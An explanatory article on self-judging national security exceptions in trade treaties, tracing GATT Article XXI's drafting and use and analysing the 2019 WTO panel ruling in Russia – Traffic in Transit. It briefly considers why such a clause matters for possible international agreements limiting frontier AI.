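# Self-judging national security exceptions: the WTO's Russia – Traffic in Transit ruling and what it means for agreements on AI risk

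## What is a self-judging security exception?

A security exception is a treaty clause that lets a state depart from its obligations to protect its security. The clause is self-judging if the state relying on it (the invoking state) decides for itself whether the conditions for doing so are met. A whole clause can be self-judging, or only some of its words. The best-known example is Article XXI of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), written in 1947. For about seventy years, governments disagreed over how far anyone could check a state's claim under Article XXI. No tribunal settled the question until 2019, when a World Trade Organization (WTO) panel ruled on a dispute between Ukraine and Russia.

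### How a trade dispute reaches a panel

The GATT is a treaty on trade in goods. Its members promise to keep tariffs under agreed ceilings, avoid favouring one trading partner over another, and let goods bound for third countries cross their territory. It took effect in 1948 with little organisation behind it. The WTO, which has more than 160 members, took it over in 1995 and also runs agreements on services and intellectual property.

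A WTO member with a complaint must first ask the other side for consultations. Ukraine did so in September 2016, over Russian limits on Ukrainian road and rail cargo heading through Russia to Kazakhstan and the Kyrgyz Republic. When the talks failed, Ukraine asked the Dispute Settlement Body, where every WTO member has a seat, for a panel, and the body set one up in March 2017. The two sides normally agree on the panellists, but here the WTO's Director-General chose all three at Ukraine's request. Seventeen other members took part as third parties, which may put arguments to the panel without being bound by the result. The panel issued its report, the WTO's *Russia – Measures Concerning Traffic in Transit* (2019), in April 2019.

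Under WTO rules, the accused state cannot block a panel on its own. The Dispute Settlement Body sets one up at the second meeting where the complainant asks for it, unless the members agree by consensus not to, and the same rule applies to adopting the panel's report. If the accused state loses and changes nothing, the winner can ask for permission to retaliate by withdrawing trade concessions of similar value. However, the WTO's appeal court, the Appellate Body, has been unable to hear appeals since December 2019 because the United States has blocked the appointment of new members. A losing state can now leave a dispute unresolved by appealing to it. *The Conundrum of the Essential Security Exception* (Kho, McNamara and colleagues, 2024) describes this as an appeal "into the void".

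### The text of Article XXI

Article XXI has three paragraphs, which share an opening clause saying that nothing in the agreement "shall be construed" to require or prevent certain actions. Under paragraph (a), a member need not hand over information if it considers disclosure contrary to its essential security interests. Under paragraph (c), the agreement does not prevent a member from meeting its peacekeeping duties under the United Nations Charter, such as carrying out sanctions that the Security Council has ordered.

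Paragraph (b) is the one that states fight over. It protects any action that a member takes "which it considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests". Those opening words are the chapeau, French for "hat". Below the chapeau come three listed circumstances, and the action has to fit at least one of them:

- (i) it relates to fissionable materials, the stuff of nuclear reactors and bombs, or to the materials they come from;
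- (ii) it relates to trade in arms, ammunition and "implements of war", or to trade in other goods for supplying a military establishment;
- (iii) it is "taken in time of war or other emergency in international relations".

The words "it considers" appear in (a) and (b) but not in (c). The preceding article, Article XX, lets members restrict trade to protect public morals, health and so on, provided that they do not discriminate arbitrarily or use these aims to disguise protectionism. Article XXI has no such proviso. Nearly fifty years later, the negotiators of the services and intellectual property agreements copied Article XXI almost word for word, as the texts printed side by side in *International Trade Law Through the Cases* (Weiler, Arato and colleagues, 2025) show. The services version adds a duty to inform the other members of security measures "to the fullest extent possible".

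Paragraph (b) of Article XXI can be read in three ways, depending on how much of it the words "which it considers" govern. Suppose a state closes its border to a neighbour's grain and cites its security. On the narrowest reading, the state decides only whether the ban is necessary. A panel may still review whether the interest that the ban protects is an essential security interest (domestic farming probably isn't) and whether there is a war or an emergency. On a middle reading, the state also decides what its essential security interests are, and the panel decides only whether there is a war or an emergency. On the widest reading, the state decides that too, and the panel can only record that the state has invoked Article XXI, which is what Russia asked the panel to do in its dispute with Ukraine.

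The grammar allows all three readings. The WTO panel acknowledged this before it rejected the widest one on other grounds. Whether Article XXI is self-judging therefore depends on which part of it is meant. The United States and Russia have argued that all of paragraph (b) is self-judging. Most other governments that took a position in the Russian case accepted that some of it is.

### Other ways out of a treaty

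A security exception is one of several ways a state can escape a treaty obligation, and these are easy to confuse.

A scope exclusion means that a treaty never applies to a given subject. For example, the 1944 Chicago Convention on civil aviation does not apply to military aircraft. An air force that ignores the convention's rules for airliners therefore does not need to invoke an exception or answer to anyone under those rules.

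A withdrawal right lets a state leave a treaty altogether. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which limits the spread of nuclear weapons, allows a member to quit on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. North Korea announced its withdrawal on that ground in 2003.

A reservation is a statement a state makes when it joins a treaty, saying that it does not accept some provision or accepts it only in part. When France and Britain joined the 1925 Geneva Protocol against chemical and biological warfare, they reserved the right to stop observing it towards an enemy that broke it first.

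What sets the security exception apart is that the state stays in the treaty, keeps the benefits, and drops an obligation for as long as it says its security requires. Other members find out when it happens, or later. A reservation at least warns them in advance, and a withdrawal costs the departing state whatever the treaty was giving it. The exception is cheaper for the state that uses it, which is why the question of who checks the claim comes up with so much more force. (Self-judging language can appear in the other devices as well. The withdrawal clause of the Non-Proliferation Treaty turns on what the departing state "decides".)

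### The drafting of the clause, 1946–47

Article XXI of the GATT was first written for the charter of the International Trade Organization (ITO), which the United States proposed after the Second World War. Negotiators worked on the charter in London, New York, Geneva and finally Havana. They meant the GATT as a stopgap that would put the tariff cuts into effect early, and they took its clauses from the charter. Congress then refused to ratify the charter and the ITO never came into being, but the GATT remained in force, including the security clause.

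The United States wrote most of that clause while its own agencies disagreed about it. *Trade Multilateralism and U.S. National Security* (Pinchis-Paulsen 2020) reconstructs their dispute from the archives. The State Department treated security as an exception to free trade, while the War and Navy Departments treated free trade as the exception. In 1946 the military side complained that the draft exceptions were much too narrow, especially for controlling raw materials. State Department officials replied that anything broader would give other countries a "carte blanche" to break their commitments. Even so, Kho and colleagues show that both sides were then mostly arguing about which body should review a security claim: the ITO's own board, the International Court of Justice or the UN Security Council.

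The early drafts support this. The American draft of September 1946 put the security exceptions in one list with all the others, without the words "it considers". The London meeting kept a right of appeal to the International Court of Justice in security matters. Britain worried about abuse, and at New York the negotiators put a ban on arbitrary discrimination and disguised protectionism at the head of the whole list. In May 1947 the United States proposed moving the security exceptions to the end of the charter, where they would apply to every chapter and the ban would no longer cover them.

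A State Department lawyer then added the phrase "which it may deem necessary" to an internal draft in June. Kho and colleagues report that the lawyer said the phrase was meant to let each member judge only necessity. The United States first proposed text with a form of the word "considers" to other delegations in July. *The Drafting History of GATT Article XXI* (2018), a post on a trade-law blog, traces how the word moved from the head of the clause into its sub-paragraphs by the end of August.

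The delegation voted at Geneva in early July on what it meant by the security clause. The War Department's representative wanted a new paragraph giving each member "independent power of interpretation" over the clause and exempting it from the charter's dispute procedures. The opponents thought this would wreck the charter. One of them said that "it would be far better to abandon all work on the Charter" than to offer a legal escape to anyone who claimed national security. The delegates also considered two wordings. One would have protected any action that a member considers "to be necessary and to relate to" the listed subjects, so the member would judge both whether the action was necessary and whether it related to those subjects. The other kept the older phrase "relating to", which they understood to let the member judge only necessity. The opponents won, and the delegation chose "relating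 to".

Drafting history rarely addresses a later dispute this directly. The WTO panel relied on legal scholar Kenneth Vandevelde's study of the delegation's minutes and treated the episode as evidence against the widest reading. The United States has since argued that the majority turned the War Department down because it thought the existing text already protected American freedom of action. Kho and colleagues doubt this because a State Department representative told the delegation that the United States could not be harmed by the ITO examining whether American measures "were in fact taken in the interest of national security". That assurance would be odd if the clause ruled out such an examination.

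Other governments saw none of this, but they heard the clause discussed on 24 July 1947. The Dutch delegate said that "essential security interests" was hard to understand and "possibly a very big loophole in the whole Charter". The delegate asked whether the fact that several peace treaties were still unsigned counted as an emergency, and whether the Netherlands could cite it to build up its own agriculture, whatever the charter said. The American delegate, John Leddy, answered that an exception for anything related to security would "permit anything under the sun", and that the drafters had tried to confine the clause to real security needs. By "emergency" they had in mind the two years before the United States entered the war, when it already kept its foreign trade under rigid control. Leddy said there had to be some latitude, because a text that was too tight would forbid real security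 measures, while one that was too broad would let countries pass off commercial measures as security. "It is really a question of a balance," he said. The chairman added, perhaps with resignation, that the atmosphere inside the ITO would be the only efficient guarantee against abuse.

Australia then asked whether the clause would fall outside the dispute procedures once it moved to the end of the charter. Leddy said no. Nobody could claim that an action under the security clause violated the charter, but a member that suffered from the action could still seek "redress of some kind". This is the idea behind a non-violation complaint, a claim for compensation or rebalancing when a lawful measure has taken away an expected benefit. Australia was satisfied and withdrew its reservation. Both sides of the modern argument quote Leddy's answer, but it does not settle the argument, because the delegates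 never asked who decides whether an action falls under the clause.

There is also evidence for the self-judging reading. *More GATT Article XXI Negotiating History* (2018) reproduces an American summary of the new draft from September 1947, which describes the security exceptions as worded so that members can apply them "as they themselves determine". The words "Senate Finance Committee" appear next to that sentence. The committee's chairman had objected strongly to any outside body judging American security measures, and the State Department had promised Congress wording that would prevent it. The summary is therefore evidence of what the administration was telling senators, and perhaps of what many officials by then believed, but it is poor evidence of what the other governments agreed to.

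At the Havana conference, Britain had the clause reworded to cover action a member considers necessary for its security "where such action" relates to one of the listed subjects. This made the listed circumstances look much more like a separate condition. But states had already settled the text of the GATT in October 1947, so it kept the older, more ambiguous sentence.

### Seventy years without a ruling

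Governments began to invoke the clause almost at once. In 1949 Czechoslovakia complained that the United States was refusing export licences for goods bound for Eastern Europe while granting them for countries in the Marshall Plan. The United States cited Article XXI and would not name the goods it considered most strategic. Czechoslovakia warned that on such a view "practically everything may be a possible element of war potential". Britain replied that "every country must be the judge in the last resort" on its own security. The members voted 17 to 1 against Czechoslovakia, with three abstentions. We can draw few legal conclusions from the vote, since it came at the start of the Cold War and only Czechoslovakia voted for its complaint.

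Security claims that looked commercial fared worse. In 1951 Congress restricted dairy imports in a statute that called the restriction necessary for essential security interests in the existing emergency. Denmark agreed with Canada that national security had little to do with "the import control of cheese". The American government did not defend the restriction and admitted that it broke the GATT. Each year until 1959, the members authorised a Dutch quota on American wheat flour in response. In 1975 Sweden imposed import quotas on leather shoes, plastic shoes and rubber boots. It argued that a country needs a minimum of shoemaking capacity in case of war, and that the industry's decline threatened its "economic defence". Sweden claimed to act in "the spirit of Article XXI", which suggests some doubt that the quotas met the article's actual terms. Other members were sceptical, and in March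 1977 Sweden announced that it would drop the quotas on leather and plastic shoes that summer. Pressure from other governments could evidently substitute in part for a court, at least where the security claim was weak and the state making it cared about its standing.

During the Falklands war of 1982, the European Communities, Canada and Australia suspended imports from Argentina. They said they were exercising "inherent rights" that Article XXI merely reflected, so they didn't have to notify anyone or justify the measures. Spain thought Britain could rely on the clause but doubted that countries outside the conflict could. Argentina asked for a formal interpretation, including whether a state with no part in a conflict could decide for itself that the conflict was an emergency. In November 1982, GATT members decided that they should inform each other of security measures "to the fullest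 extent possible" and that those affected kept their full rights under the GATT. They left the interpretation of Article XXI for later.

The closest thing to a test came in 1985, when the United States banned all trade with Nicaragua. Nicaragua said it was absurd that a country of its size could threaten American security. The United States replied that Article XXI left the judgement to each member and that the GATT had no competence in such matters. It eventually accepted a panel, on condition that the panel not examine "the validity of or motivation for" its use of Article XXI. The panel therefore concluded that it could find the United States neither in compliance with the GATT nor in breach of it. It also declined to rule on the non-violation claim because no available remedy would have helped Nicaragua, since the embargo had already cut the trade that Nicaragua could have suspended in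 retaliation. Minutes collected by the WTO panel show that the United States asked several times for the report to be adopted, and that Nicaragua would not support a report that had left its complaint unexamined. They contradict Kho and colleagues, who write that the United States blocked adoption.

Nobody got an answer in all that time, in large part because of procedure. Until 1989 the GATT worked by consensus, so the accused state could refuse a panel, bargain over what it could examine, or veto its report. After the rules changed, the problem was bad luck. Yugoslavia obtained a panel in 1992 to challenge European sanctions, with no limits on what it could examine, but then the country broke up. Colombia obtained one in 2000 to challenge a Nicaraguan tax that grew out of a maritime boundary dispute, but nobody ever appointed the panellists.

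Governments were also reluctant to find out whether the exception was self-judging. Several said openly that a trade body would damage itself by judging wars and embargoes, and most used the clause sparingly, which kept the ambiguity tolerable. *The National Security Exception at the WTO* (Pinchis-Paulsen, Saggi and Mavroidis, 2024) describes the GATT's security exceptions as "practically in hibernation until recently". The WTO panel searched the whole record and found no sign of a shared understanding, but it noted that members had mostly invoked the emergency provision during armed conflict or acute crisis.

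### Why the question arises for frontier AI

In October 2022 the United States restricted Chinese firms' access to advanced semiconductor technology. China challenged the restrictions at the WTO, and the United States replied, according to Kho and colleagues, that national security is not the WTO's business. Chips of this kind train frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems and the ones that developers are building to surpass them. An international agreement to limit such systems would restrict a technology with obvious military uses, so some governments would probably insist on a clause like Article XXI before signing. The loophole that worried the Dutch delegate would then be a worse problem, because the project a state exempted on security grounds could be the danger the agreement was supposed to prevent.

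## What did the panel decide in Russia – Traffic in Transit?

The panel rejected Russia's argument that nobody could review its use of Article XXI, but still ruled in Russia's favour. It found that an emergency in international relations had existed between Russia and Ukraine since 2014, and that Article XXI(b)(iii) covered all the restrictions it considered. Parts of the panel's test are strict and others are very lenient, and most of the criticism is about the lenient parts.

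### The restrictions and the complaint

The dispute grew out of the break between Russia and Ukraine in 2014. Ukraine's new government, which took power that February, chose economic integration with the European Union over joining the Eurasian Economic Union, the customs union that Russia was founding with Belarus and Kazakhstan. Russia annexed Crimea in March, and an armed conflict began in eastern Ukraine. The United States, the European Union and several other countries imposed sanctions on Russia, which responded in August 2014 by banning imports of many of their farm products, raw materials and foods. In January 2016, when Ukraine and the European Union began applying their free trade agreement, Russia extended the bans to Ukrainian goods.

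Trucks and trains from Ukraine to Kazakhstan and the Kyrgyz Republic had been crossing Russia. Russia restricted this traffic in three ways:

- In November 2014 it stopped goods under the import bans from entering Russia through Belarus on their way to other countries, if they were of a kind that needs veterinary or plant-health checks. They had to use designated checkpoints instead, and animal products also needed permits from the Kazakh and Russian authorities.
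- From 1 January 2016 all road and rail cargo from Ukraine to Kazakhstan had to enter Russia from Belarus, and could no longer cross the Ukrainian-Russian border directly. It also had to comply with rules on seals and registration cards at set control points. Cargo for the Kyrgyz Republic came under the same rules in July.
- From 1 July 2016 Russia banned two classes of goods from transit altogether: anything on which the Eurasian Economic Union charges an import duty, and anything under the import bans. The Kazakh or Kyrgyz government could ask for an exemption, but Ukraine said that Russia had never granted one.

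According to the Kyiv Post's *Russia defeats Ukraine in WTO dispute over transit ban*, Ukraine's exports to the two countries fell by nearly half in the first year of the blockade.

Ukraine presented this as an ordinary trade case. It claimed that Russia had violated Article V of the GATT, which requires members to let goods in transit cross their territory by the most convenient routes, regardless of origin, destination or place of entry. It also claimed that Russia had not published and administered its measures properly. Russia answered none of these claims on the merits. It argued that some of them fell outside the panel's mandate, and above all that the panel had no jurisdiction once Russia had invoked Article XXI. In Russia's view, a trade body could not determine what a state's essential security interests are, what their protection requires, or whether an emergency exists.

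### The panel's power to review

The WTO panel began with a rule that international courts have long followed, that a tribunal has inherent power to decide the extent of its own jurisdiction (paragraph 7.53). It then found no special procedures for security cases in the WTO's dispute rules, so the ordinary procedure applied (paragraphs 7.54 to 7.56). Russia's remaining argument was that Article XXI(b) is wholly self-judging, so the panel had to interpret the clause before it could rule on Russia's objection to its jurisdiction.

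The panel started with the widest of the three possible readings, in which the words "which it considers" also apply to the listed circumstances. The main argument against this reading, in paragraph 7.65, is that the listed circumstances are there to limit what a state may do under the chapeau. If the state also decided whether they exist, they would limit nothing and listing them would serve no purpose.

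This argument is good but not conclusive. Even on the widest reading, a state would have to claim that there was a war or an emergency, and perhaps to believe it. That would stop at least the more scrupulous governments from citing Article XXI to protect domestic industries such as shoemaking. Singapore, a third party, argued for something close to this reading. It called the existence of an emergency "inherently subjective" and wanted the panel to check, at most, that the state had acted in good faith and not capriciously.

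The panel's next argument, in paragraphs 7.66 to 7.77, is a better answer to that point because it concerns the kinds of things on the list. Whether a measure relates to fissionable materials or to arms depends on the measure and its aim, and the WTO's Appellate Body had already treated the same words, "relating to", as objective under Article XX. Whether a state acted "in time of" war depends on dates, and outsiders can establish that a war took place. An emergency in international relations is less clearly defined, but it is on the same list, and the panel reasoned that it belongs to the same category of facts.

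The panel also considered the purpose of the GATT, which members joined for secure and predictable trade. It thought that letting a member's obligations depend only on that member's will would be "entirely contrary" to this purpose (paragraph 7.79). It read the drafting history as confirming this interpretation. Invoking Article XXI(b), the panel wrote, is not an "incantation that shields a challenged measure from all scrutiny" (paragraph 7.100). It concluded that an action falls under the article only if it objectively meets the requirements of one of the listed circumstances (paragraphs 7.82 and 7.101).

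In paragraphs 7.71 to 7.76, the panel defined an emergency in international relations as a situation of armed conflict, latent armed conflict, heightened tension or crisis, or general instability in or around a state. The clause refers to war or "other" emergency, so the panel treated war as one example of a larger class. The rest of the list concerns nuclear materials and military supply, so the panel reasoned that an emergency must raise similar interests, namely defence and military interests or the maintenance of law and public order. Political and economic quarrels between members are normal and do not count on their own, however serious they seem to the governments involved.

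The end of that definition is much looser than its beginning, since most governments could point to some "heightened tension" in most years. The definition stays narrow largely because the tension must also raise defence or public order interests, and a later panel could apply that requirement strictly or generously.

### What the state decides for itself

That left the narrowest and the middle readings. The panel chose the middle one and attached conditions to it. This reading lets the state define its own essential security interests.

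The panel described essential security interests as those that relate to the core functions of the state: protecting its territory and people from external threats, and keeping law and order within (paragraph 7.130). The particular interests depend on the state's situation and how it sees that situation, so the panel left it "in general" to each member to define its own (paragraph 7.131). Members must do this in good faith, which the law of treaties requires of every state in interpreting and performing every treaty. For example, a state may not take trade interests that it agreed to deal with inside the GATT and relabel them as essential security interests to escape its commitments (paragraph 7.133).

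Paragraph 7.134 requires a state that invokes the exception to articulate its security interests well enough to show that they are genuine, because a panel cannot check interests the state won't name. Under paragraph 7.135, how much the state must say depends on the emergency. If there is a war on its border, what it might need to protect is obvious. The further the situation is from armed conflict or a breakdown of public order, the less obvious the interests are, and the more specific the state has to be.

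Good faith also applies to the link between the interests and the measure. Under the plausibility test in paragraph 7.138, the measure must not be implausible as protection for the interest that the state claims. It fails only if it is "so remote from, or unrelated to" the emergency that nobody could credibly see it as protecting those interests. The state does not have to show that the measure works, or even that it probably helps.

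The panel did not review the last element, necessity, at all. It reasoned in paragraph 7.146 that for the words "which it considers" to have any legal effect, the state must at least be the judge of whether its measure is necessary. Ukraine and the European Union had pointed to an earlier dispute over bananas, in which arbitrators reviewed a decision that WTO rules left to what a party "considers". The panel distinguished that case in paragraph 7.147 because the rule there required the party to follow certain principles when deciding, and Article XXI contains no such requirement.

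| Element | Who decides | Standard of review | Paragraphs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jurisdiction over the security claim | Panel | Full legal review | 7.53–7.58, 7.102–7.104 |
| Whether a listed circumstance, such as an emergency, exists | Panel | Objective | 7.62–7.82, 7.101 |
| Whether the state acted during the emergency | Panel | Objective, by comparing dates | 7.70, 7.124 |
| What the state's essential security interests are | State | Good faith: no relabelling of trade interests | 7.130–7.133 |
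| Whether the state has articulated those interests | Panel | Enough detail to show that they are genuine, and more the further the situation is from armed conflict | 7.134–7.135 |
| Whether the measure is connected to those interests | State, within limits that the panel checks | Plausibility test | 7.138–7.139 |
| Whether the measure is necessary | State | None | 7.146–7.147 |

Under the panel's test, good faith governs only a state's view of its interests and of how the measure serves them. A panel decides for itself whether there is an emergency in international relations. A government that sincerely believes a quarrel over fishing quotas is such an emergency would still lose, because an economic quarrel is not one. The ruling is often summarized as allowing panels to review only a state's good faith, but that is roughly what Singapore asked for, not what the panel decided.

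*The Russia - Traffic in Transit Panel Report* (2019), a post published on the International Economic Law and Policy Blog on the day of the ruling, already made this distinction. It described an "objective" analysis for the listed circumstances and a good faith analysis, with "a little less scrutiny", for the chapeau. The panel's scrutiny of necessity was lighter than that phrase suggests.

### How little Russia had to say

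The panel considered the Article XXI exception before the alleged breaches. Voon (2020), in *Russia—Measures Concerning Traffic in Transit*, points out that WTO panels normally consider breaches first, since a state that has broken no rule needs no exception. The panel explained in paragraph 7.108 that war or emergency changes the whole factual setting. It also did not need to measure how far Russia had departed from the rules, because it was not going to review necessity. In case of an appeal, the panel added that in normal times Ukraine would have made a prima facie case that all three restrictions broke the rule on freedom of transit. Russia had offered no rebuttal, so the outcome depended entirely on Article XXI.

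A party that relies on a defence in the WTO normally has to present enough evidence to raise a presumption that the defence applies. In its first submission, Russia said only that an emergency "occurred in 2014" and threatened its essential security interests. Russia explained that it was deliberately vague to keep wars and insurrections out of the WTO. Ukraine protested that Russia had left it and the panel "in the dark" about which emergency it meant, although Ukraine probably knew.

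At the second hearing, Russia asked what it called a "hypothetical question" about unrest in a neighbouring country, close to the border. In the hypothetical, the neighbour loses control of its side of the border, refugees cross, and the neighbour and other countries impose sanctions that the United Nations has not authorised. Russia asked whether that would be an emergency in international relations.

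The panel asked how closely the hypothetical matched the facts. Russia's representative replied that Russia had used a hypothetical "in order not to introduce again some information that Russia cannot disclose", then pointed to a paragraph in Ukraine's 2016 report for a routine WTO review of Ukrainian trade policy. The paragraph listed the annexation of Crimea and the military conflict in the east among the causes of Ukraine's poor economic results. Ukraine objected that these reviews are not meant for use in disputes. The panel allowed the reference because Russia was using it only to show which situation it had in mind.

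The panel found that Russia had given enough information about the emergency, and did not require Russia to describe it in its own words. In paragraph 7.119, the panel listed what Russia had conveyed: when the situation began, that it involved Ukraine, that it affected the security of the border, that it had led to sanctions, and that it was public knowledge.

The evidence that this situation was an emergency came largely from Ukraine, whose exhibits included two UN General Assembly resolutions. The first, from March 2014, showed that relations between the two countries had become an international concern. The second, from December 2016, condemned the occupation of Crimea and referred to the Geneva Conventions, which apply in armed conflict. In paragraphs 7.122 and 7.123, the panel concluded from these resolutions and the sanctions against Russia that there was an emergency. *Separating the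 Political from the Economic* (Crivelli and Pinchis-Paulsen, 2021) reports that Ukraine asked the panel to add a sentence saying that Russia had never relied on the resolutions, and that the panel refused. The panel dealt with timing in one paragraph, since Russia had introduced all three restrictions between November 2014 and July 2016.

Russia also did not explicitly state its essential security interests, as the panel acknowledged in paragraph 7.136. But Russia's hypothetical had touched on the security of the border, and the situation was very close to what the panel called the "hard core" of war or armed conflict, where a state has to give the least detail under the sliding scale. In paragraph 7.137, the panel called Russia's articulation "minimally satisfactory" despite its "allusiveness", though a state could probably not say much less and still pass.

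Russia also argued that it didn't have to explain itself any further because of Article XXI(a), the paragraph on withholding information. Ukraine answered that a state cannot use paragraph (a) to avoid proving its case under paragraph (b). The panel recorded both arguments in paragraph 7.129 but never ruled on them. It didn't need to, because it had decided that the little Russia had said was enough.

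The gap could matter a great deal in another case. If a state may invoke paragraph (b) and then cite paragraph (a) in response to every question, the duty to articulate its interests means very little. Crivelli and Pinchis-Paulsen quote the trade lawyer Isabelle Van Damme, who warned that this would "considerably undermine a complainant's right of defense". They also recall the legal scholar Michael Hahn's 1991 proposal that a state refusing to give a panel the information it needs could lose the protection of Article XXI. The state could then keep its secrets, but it might lose the case. The panel may have avoided the question because Russia might have walked out of the proceedings if pressed.

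### Applying the plausibility test

Ukraine argued that Russia imposed the 2016 restrictions to punish it for its free trade agreement with the European Union. The panel accepted much of this. In paragraph 7.141 it found that Ukraine's evidence established that the 2016 measures were direct or immediate responses to the agreement taking effect, but it called this "only a partial explanation". Ukraine's turn towards the European Union was part of the same chain of events as the change of government, the collapse in relations and the sanctions, so the restrictions were also connected to the emergency.

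The panel connected the 2014 restrictions in a similar way. They prevented goods from getting around Russia's import bans, which were a response to the sanctions, which were in turn a response to the emergency. The panel drew a more direct connection in paragraph 7.144, noting that all the restrictions affected traffic from Ukraine, particularly across a border whose security the emergency had put in doubt. Ukraine had shown that some trade still crossed that border, but the panel did not think this changed its analysis. It concluded in paragraph 7.145 that the link between the measures and the emergency was not so remote as to be implausible, so it was for Russia to judge whether the measures were necessary.

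The panel applied a slightly different test from the one it stated. The test in paragraph 7.138 is whether a measure could plausibly protect an interest. The panel then mostly examined whether the measure had something to do with the emergency, which is much easier to show. In a serious conflict, almost everything one side does to the other has something to do with the conflict, including plain commercial retaliation. Crivelli and Pinchis-Paulsen call the panel's assessment "circular" for this reason. Only the point about the border ties the restrictions to something Russia might have been protecting, and the panel gave it a single paragraph.

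### Objections to the ruling

When WTO members met to adopt the report on 26 April 2019, Ukraine complained that the panel had taken over the burden of proof and made Russia's case for it. Voon records that the United States said the same. The panel had already answered this objection when the parties commented on its draft. It agreed that it must not make a party's case, but said that it could develop its own legal reasoning and was not bound by the parties' interpretations. That is a fair answer on the law. The panel was more open to criticism on the facts, because it filled out Russia's hints with evidence from Ukraine's exhibits. But the evidence was on the record and nobody seriously disputed it. It would have been absurd to rule that no emergency existed between Russia and Ukraine in 2016 because Russia had been reluctant to describe it.

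A more troubling objection is that Russia benefited from an emergency that it had done much to create. The panel held in paragraph 7.121 that it did not matter who was responsible for the situation. The blog post points out that the United States could cite the same paragraph if it were accused of creating its own emergency. At the extreme, this reasoning would let a state attack its neighbour and then rely on the war to restrict the neighbour's trade.

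The main reply is that deciding who started a conflict is outside a trade panel's role. The text of Article XXI does not make the exception depend on who started it. To read in such a condition, the panel would have had to decide who was to blame for the events of 2014, which it said in paragraph 7.5 was not its function. The parties also disagreed about blame, and Russia claimed that Ukraine and the European Union had acted unlawfully towards it. A panel of three people was in a poor position to settle that dispute when neither side was willing to discuss the war directly. This explains why the panel left the question alone, but Ukraine still had to bear the trade restrictions on top of the annexation.

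Others object that the test is too weak. The blog post called the plausibility standard "pretty loose". The legal scholar Viktoriia Lapa, whose 2020 article Crivelli and Pinchis-Paulsen draw on, argued that the panel made it easy for Russia to justify itself by asking for very little detail about the emergency. She also thought the panel should have considered why Russia had imposed partial restrictions instead of a full embargo if its security was really at stake.

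Voon defends the panel's approach. In her view, it closed a major loophole by judging the listed circumstances objectively, and it deferred to governments on the questions they care about most by requiring so little under the chapeau. That deference also weakened the case of those who accuse the WTO of usurping governments' role. Voon saw a real danger that the United States would leave the organisation if panels construed the exception too strictly, and judged the result "balanced and defensible". Russia said almost nothing and won because there was an armed conflict next door, but under the sliding scale a state without such a conflict would have to say more. The blog post expresses doubts about the standard, but suggests that the United States might struggle to meet even this one in defending its steel and aluminium tariffs.

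The lack of a total embargo is weak evidence of bad faith. States in conflict often keep some trade going because they or third countries need it, and a rule that accepted only a total embargo as a sign of good faith would push them towards more drastic measures.

### The economic evidence

The most detailed criticism comes from the economic half of the study by Crivelli and Pinchis-Paulsen, who argue that data the panel never asked for would have shown commercial motives. They first tracked the value of Ukraine's exports by destination from 2008 to 2018 to see whether exports to Kazakhstan and the Kyrgyz Republic followed a different pattern from the rest. Then they took the products Ukraine exported most to each of the two countries in 2013, before the conflict, and looked up the Eurasian Economic Union's import duty on each. They multiplied the value of these exports by the lowest duty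 rate in each product group to get a minimum estimate of the duty involved.

Ukraine's exports to Kazakhstan fell by 49% in 2014, from $2.1 billion to $1.07 billion. They fell by another third in 2015, and then by 44% in 2016, from $713 million to $400 million. Exports to the Kyrgyz Republic fell by 24%, 26% and 47% in the same three years. Ukraine's exports to other countries were falling too, but in 2017 exports started to recover everywhere except in these two markets. Even exports to Russia rose that year.

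The lack of a recovery is good evidence that the 2016 restrictions did lasting damage. The earlier falls are weaker evidence of harm from Russia's measures. Exports to Kazakhstan halved in 2014, when the only transit restriction in force covered certain animal and plant products and began only in November, while Ukraine's main exports to Kazakhstan were steel pipes, rails and railway wagons. The war itself probably explains much of that fall, and Ukraine had said in its own trade policy report that the conflict was hurting its economy.

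Crivelli and Pinchis-Paulsen also compare the fall in 2016 with a forecast that Ryzhenkov and colleagues made that year. The detour through Belarus added about 600 kilometres, or 17%, to the journey from Kyiv to Astana, and a day or two for trucks. Ryzhenkov and colleagues forecast that if all cargo moved to this route, Ukraine would lose only $13 million, or 1.9% of its 2015 exports to Kazakhstan. Exports fell by 44%, so Crivelli and Pinchis-Paulsen conclude that the forecast was much too low. But the forecast assumed that cargo could still travel through Belarus, and from July 2016 Russia banned dutiable goods on that route as well. The gap between the forecast and the actual fall may therefore be due more to the ban than to the detour. The route that avoided Russia, across the Black Sea, the Caucasus and the Caspian, was 1,900 kilometres longer and took trucks an extra six or seven days.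 Ryzhenkov and colleagues forecast a loss of $405 million if exporters relied on that route alone.

The product data bear more directly on motive. Most of Ukraine's leading exports to the two countries were subject to duty, often at 10% to 20%, so a ban on dutiable goods affected most of the traffic. In 2013, Ukraine exported $153 million of rails to Kazakhstan, on which the 15% duty came to about $23 million. For eleven of the leading products together, the duty came to at least $70 million.

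The ban also treated similar goods differently in odd ways. Railway passenger coaches built for a top speed of 140 to 250 kilometres an hour carried a 10% duty, so Russia banned them from transit. Faster coaches were duty-free and could still cross. Most steel pipe for oil and gas lines was dutiable, but pipe with a heavy concrete shell was not. Someone choosing goods for their danger to Russia would not sort them this way. Crivelli and Pinchis-Paulsen conclude that a real security measure would have covered all goods in transit, or goods chosen by some security criterion, and that a product's duty status "rules out" a plausible link to security.

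Their evidence of a commercial motive is more convincing than their explanation of it. They say that tariff revenue determined which goods Russia banned, but a ban on dutiable goods loses the duty, and they acknowledge that it cost both sides revenue. The WTO panel's account of the background suggests a likelier motive. Russia had worried that its free trade with Ukraine would let European goods in under a Ukrainian label. A government worried about that would care most about dutiable goods, because those are the ones worth smuggling past customs. This motive is still commercial and has little to do with refugees or unrest at the border.

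The three restrictions also differ in how well they fit a security purpose. The detour through Belarus is the easiest to defend, since it kept Ukrainian trucks away from a stretch of border near the fighting, and a state that is nervous about one border may reasonably send traffic to another. Crivelli and Pinchis-Paulsen instead take the longer route as a sign that the measure had little to do with security, and they can only guess at Russia's reasons, such as better security at the border posts between Ukraine and Belarus. The ban on dutiable goods is much harder to explain as a security measure, because it applied to trucks coming through Belarus too. The panel treated the two 2016 measures together and never asked what the ban added to the detour. It had the power to request more information from the parties and would have done well to use it here.

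States in conflict try to weaken each other's economies, and a government may see that as protecting its own security. If economic pressure counts as protection, even the ban is a plausible security measure, because it hits most of Ukraine's trade at little cost to Russia, and the customs list is just a convenient way to administer it. Crivelli and Pinchis-Paulsen note that the panel left open whether such pressure counts. This question matters more than the trade figures, because if the answer is yes, it is hard to think of a trade restriction against an adversary that would fail the plausibility test.

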